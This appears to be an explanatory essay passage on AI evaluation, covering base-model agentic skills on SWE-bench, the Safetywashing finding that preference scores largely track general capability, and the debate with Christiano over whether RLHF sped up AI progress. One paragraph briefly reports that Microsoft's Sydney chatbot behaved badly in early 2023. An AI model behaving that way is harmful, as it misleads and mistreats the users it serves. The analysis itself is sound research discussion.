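*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) looks at where base models go wrong on SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to fix reported problems in real software. It tested versions of Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5. The Qwen base model already edited code and ran tests in a large share of its attempts, but it was weakest at recovering from mistakes, refining its work and finishing. The post-trained models did these things more consistently, though they ran in a different scaffold, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training. If recovery is the main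 weakness, that would explain why modest improvements at each step make such a difference to whole tasks.

A poor score on a short test doesn't show that a base model lacks what an agent needs. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten base models' scores on ordinary coding tests with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation ranged from 0.83 for one test to −0.39 for HumanEval. With only ten pairs, −0.39 could easily be due to chance, but HumanEval was little help in predicting which base models would become good agents.

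### Preference scores and general capability

Another way to test whether preference scores reflect capability is to check whether more capable models get higher preference scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which explained about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

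They then ranked the models by capability and by preference score, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

| Preference test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that preference scores largely measure general capability and compute, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safety advance. The figures are uncertain. Even if all 26 models had Chatbot Arena ratings, the 95% interval for the correlation between those ratings and capability would run from about 30% to 80%.

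A correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of training any one of them. Suppose three models of increasing size score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam and 30, 50 and 70 on a preference test. Preference optimization then adds 20 points to each preference score and nothing to the exam scores. The correlation is perfect before and after training, and it would also be perfect if training had added 10 points to every exam score.

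The models in the study differ in size, data and pre-training compute, all of which can raise both kinds of score. Among base models alone, the correlation between MT-Bench and capability was still 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so the association doesn't depend on preference optimization. To measure the effect of preference optimization, an analyst needs both scores for the same model before and after that training. The two scores can change in opposite directions. For example, fine-tuning on Chatbot Arena conversations doubled one model's win rate while its MMLU score fell slightly.

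### Did RLHF speed up AI progress?

The distinction between usability and capability also matters in the dispute among AI safety researchers over whether work on RLHF hastened dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his RLHF work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He also argues that RLHF doesn't seem to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, and that it affects progress indirectly, by making AI more useful.

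Christiano's main critic in the comments replies that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic credits most of this to RLHF, arguing that it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano points out that the underlying model had also improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily try a conversational model at a time when few people had noticed how good language models were, and that SFT on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

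Two earlier OpenAI models offer a rough test of that claim. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Several commenters who had used the models also thought the larger improvement came before RLHF, though others found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may have had different training data. Both also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows only what reinforcement learning added beyond fine-tuning on highly rated answers, not what the ratings added.

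The critic's counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly enough in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". The critic believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did.

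Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. This effect might not show up in average scores, even if it mattered a great deal to a product. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quote an estimate that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each visitor saw one answer, a model that gave a scandalous answer once in 1,000 times would give 13,000 of them a day, compared with 130 for a model that did so once in 100,000.

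By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about the causes. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) by one or two weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the money would go directly towards AGI. Both guesses were rough and concerned ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF.

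| Claim | Who makes it | Does it rest on usability or capability? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF made ChatGPT successful enough to attract billions in investment | The critic | Usability | How users and investors respond to an equally accessible SFT chatbot |
| SFT on good conversations would have done about as well | Christiano | Usability | Win rates and rates of unacceptable answers for SFT and RLHF versions of one model |
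| RLHF doesn't directly increase the capabilities most relevant to risk | Christiano | Capability | Repeated sampling and long agent tasks, before and after RLHF |
| Avoiding RLHF would hide what models can do and make later progress more abrupt | Christiano | Capability that already exists before RLHF | Whether well-prompted SFT models can match RLHF models |

The critic's argument could hold even if RLHF added no capability, because a chatbot that is easier to use can attract money for larger pre-training runs, which do add capabilities. Showing that RLHF only elicits existing abilities therefore wouldn't refute the argument. A large CEG, such as the 3,900 for InstructGPT, wouldn't prove it either, because CEG doesn't measure how investors behaved.

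Christiano's warning about abrupt progress depends on RLHF eliciting abilities that models already have. Avoiding RLHF only postpones the surprise if those abilities are already there but hard to see, whereas it would delay the abilities too if RLHF creates them.

His claim about risk is hardest to assess for agents. A more reliable agent is more dangerous on a long, unsupervised task, even if the earlier model could have done every step. To measure RLHF's share of METR's result, someone would have to run the same tasks with the same scaffold on an SFT checkpoint and the RLHF model trained from it, with enough attempts to tell reliability from new ability.
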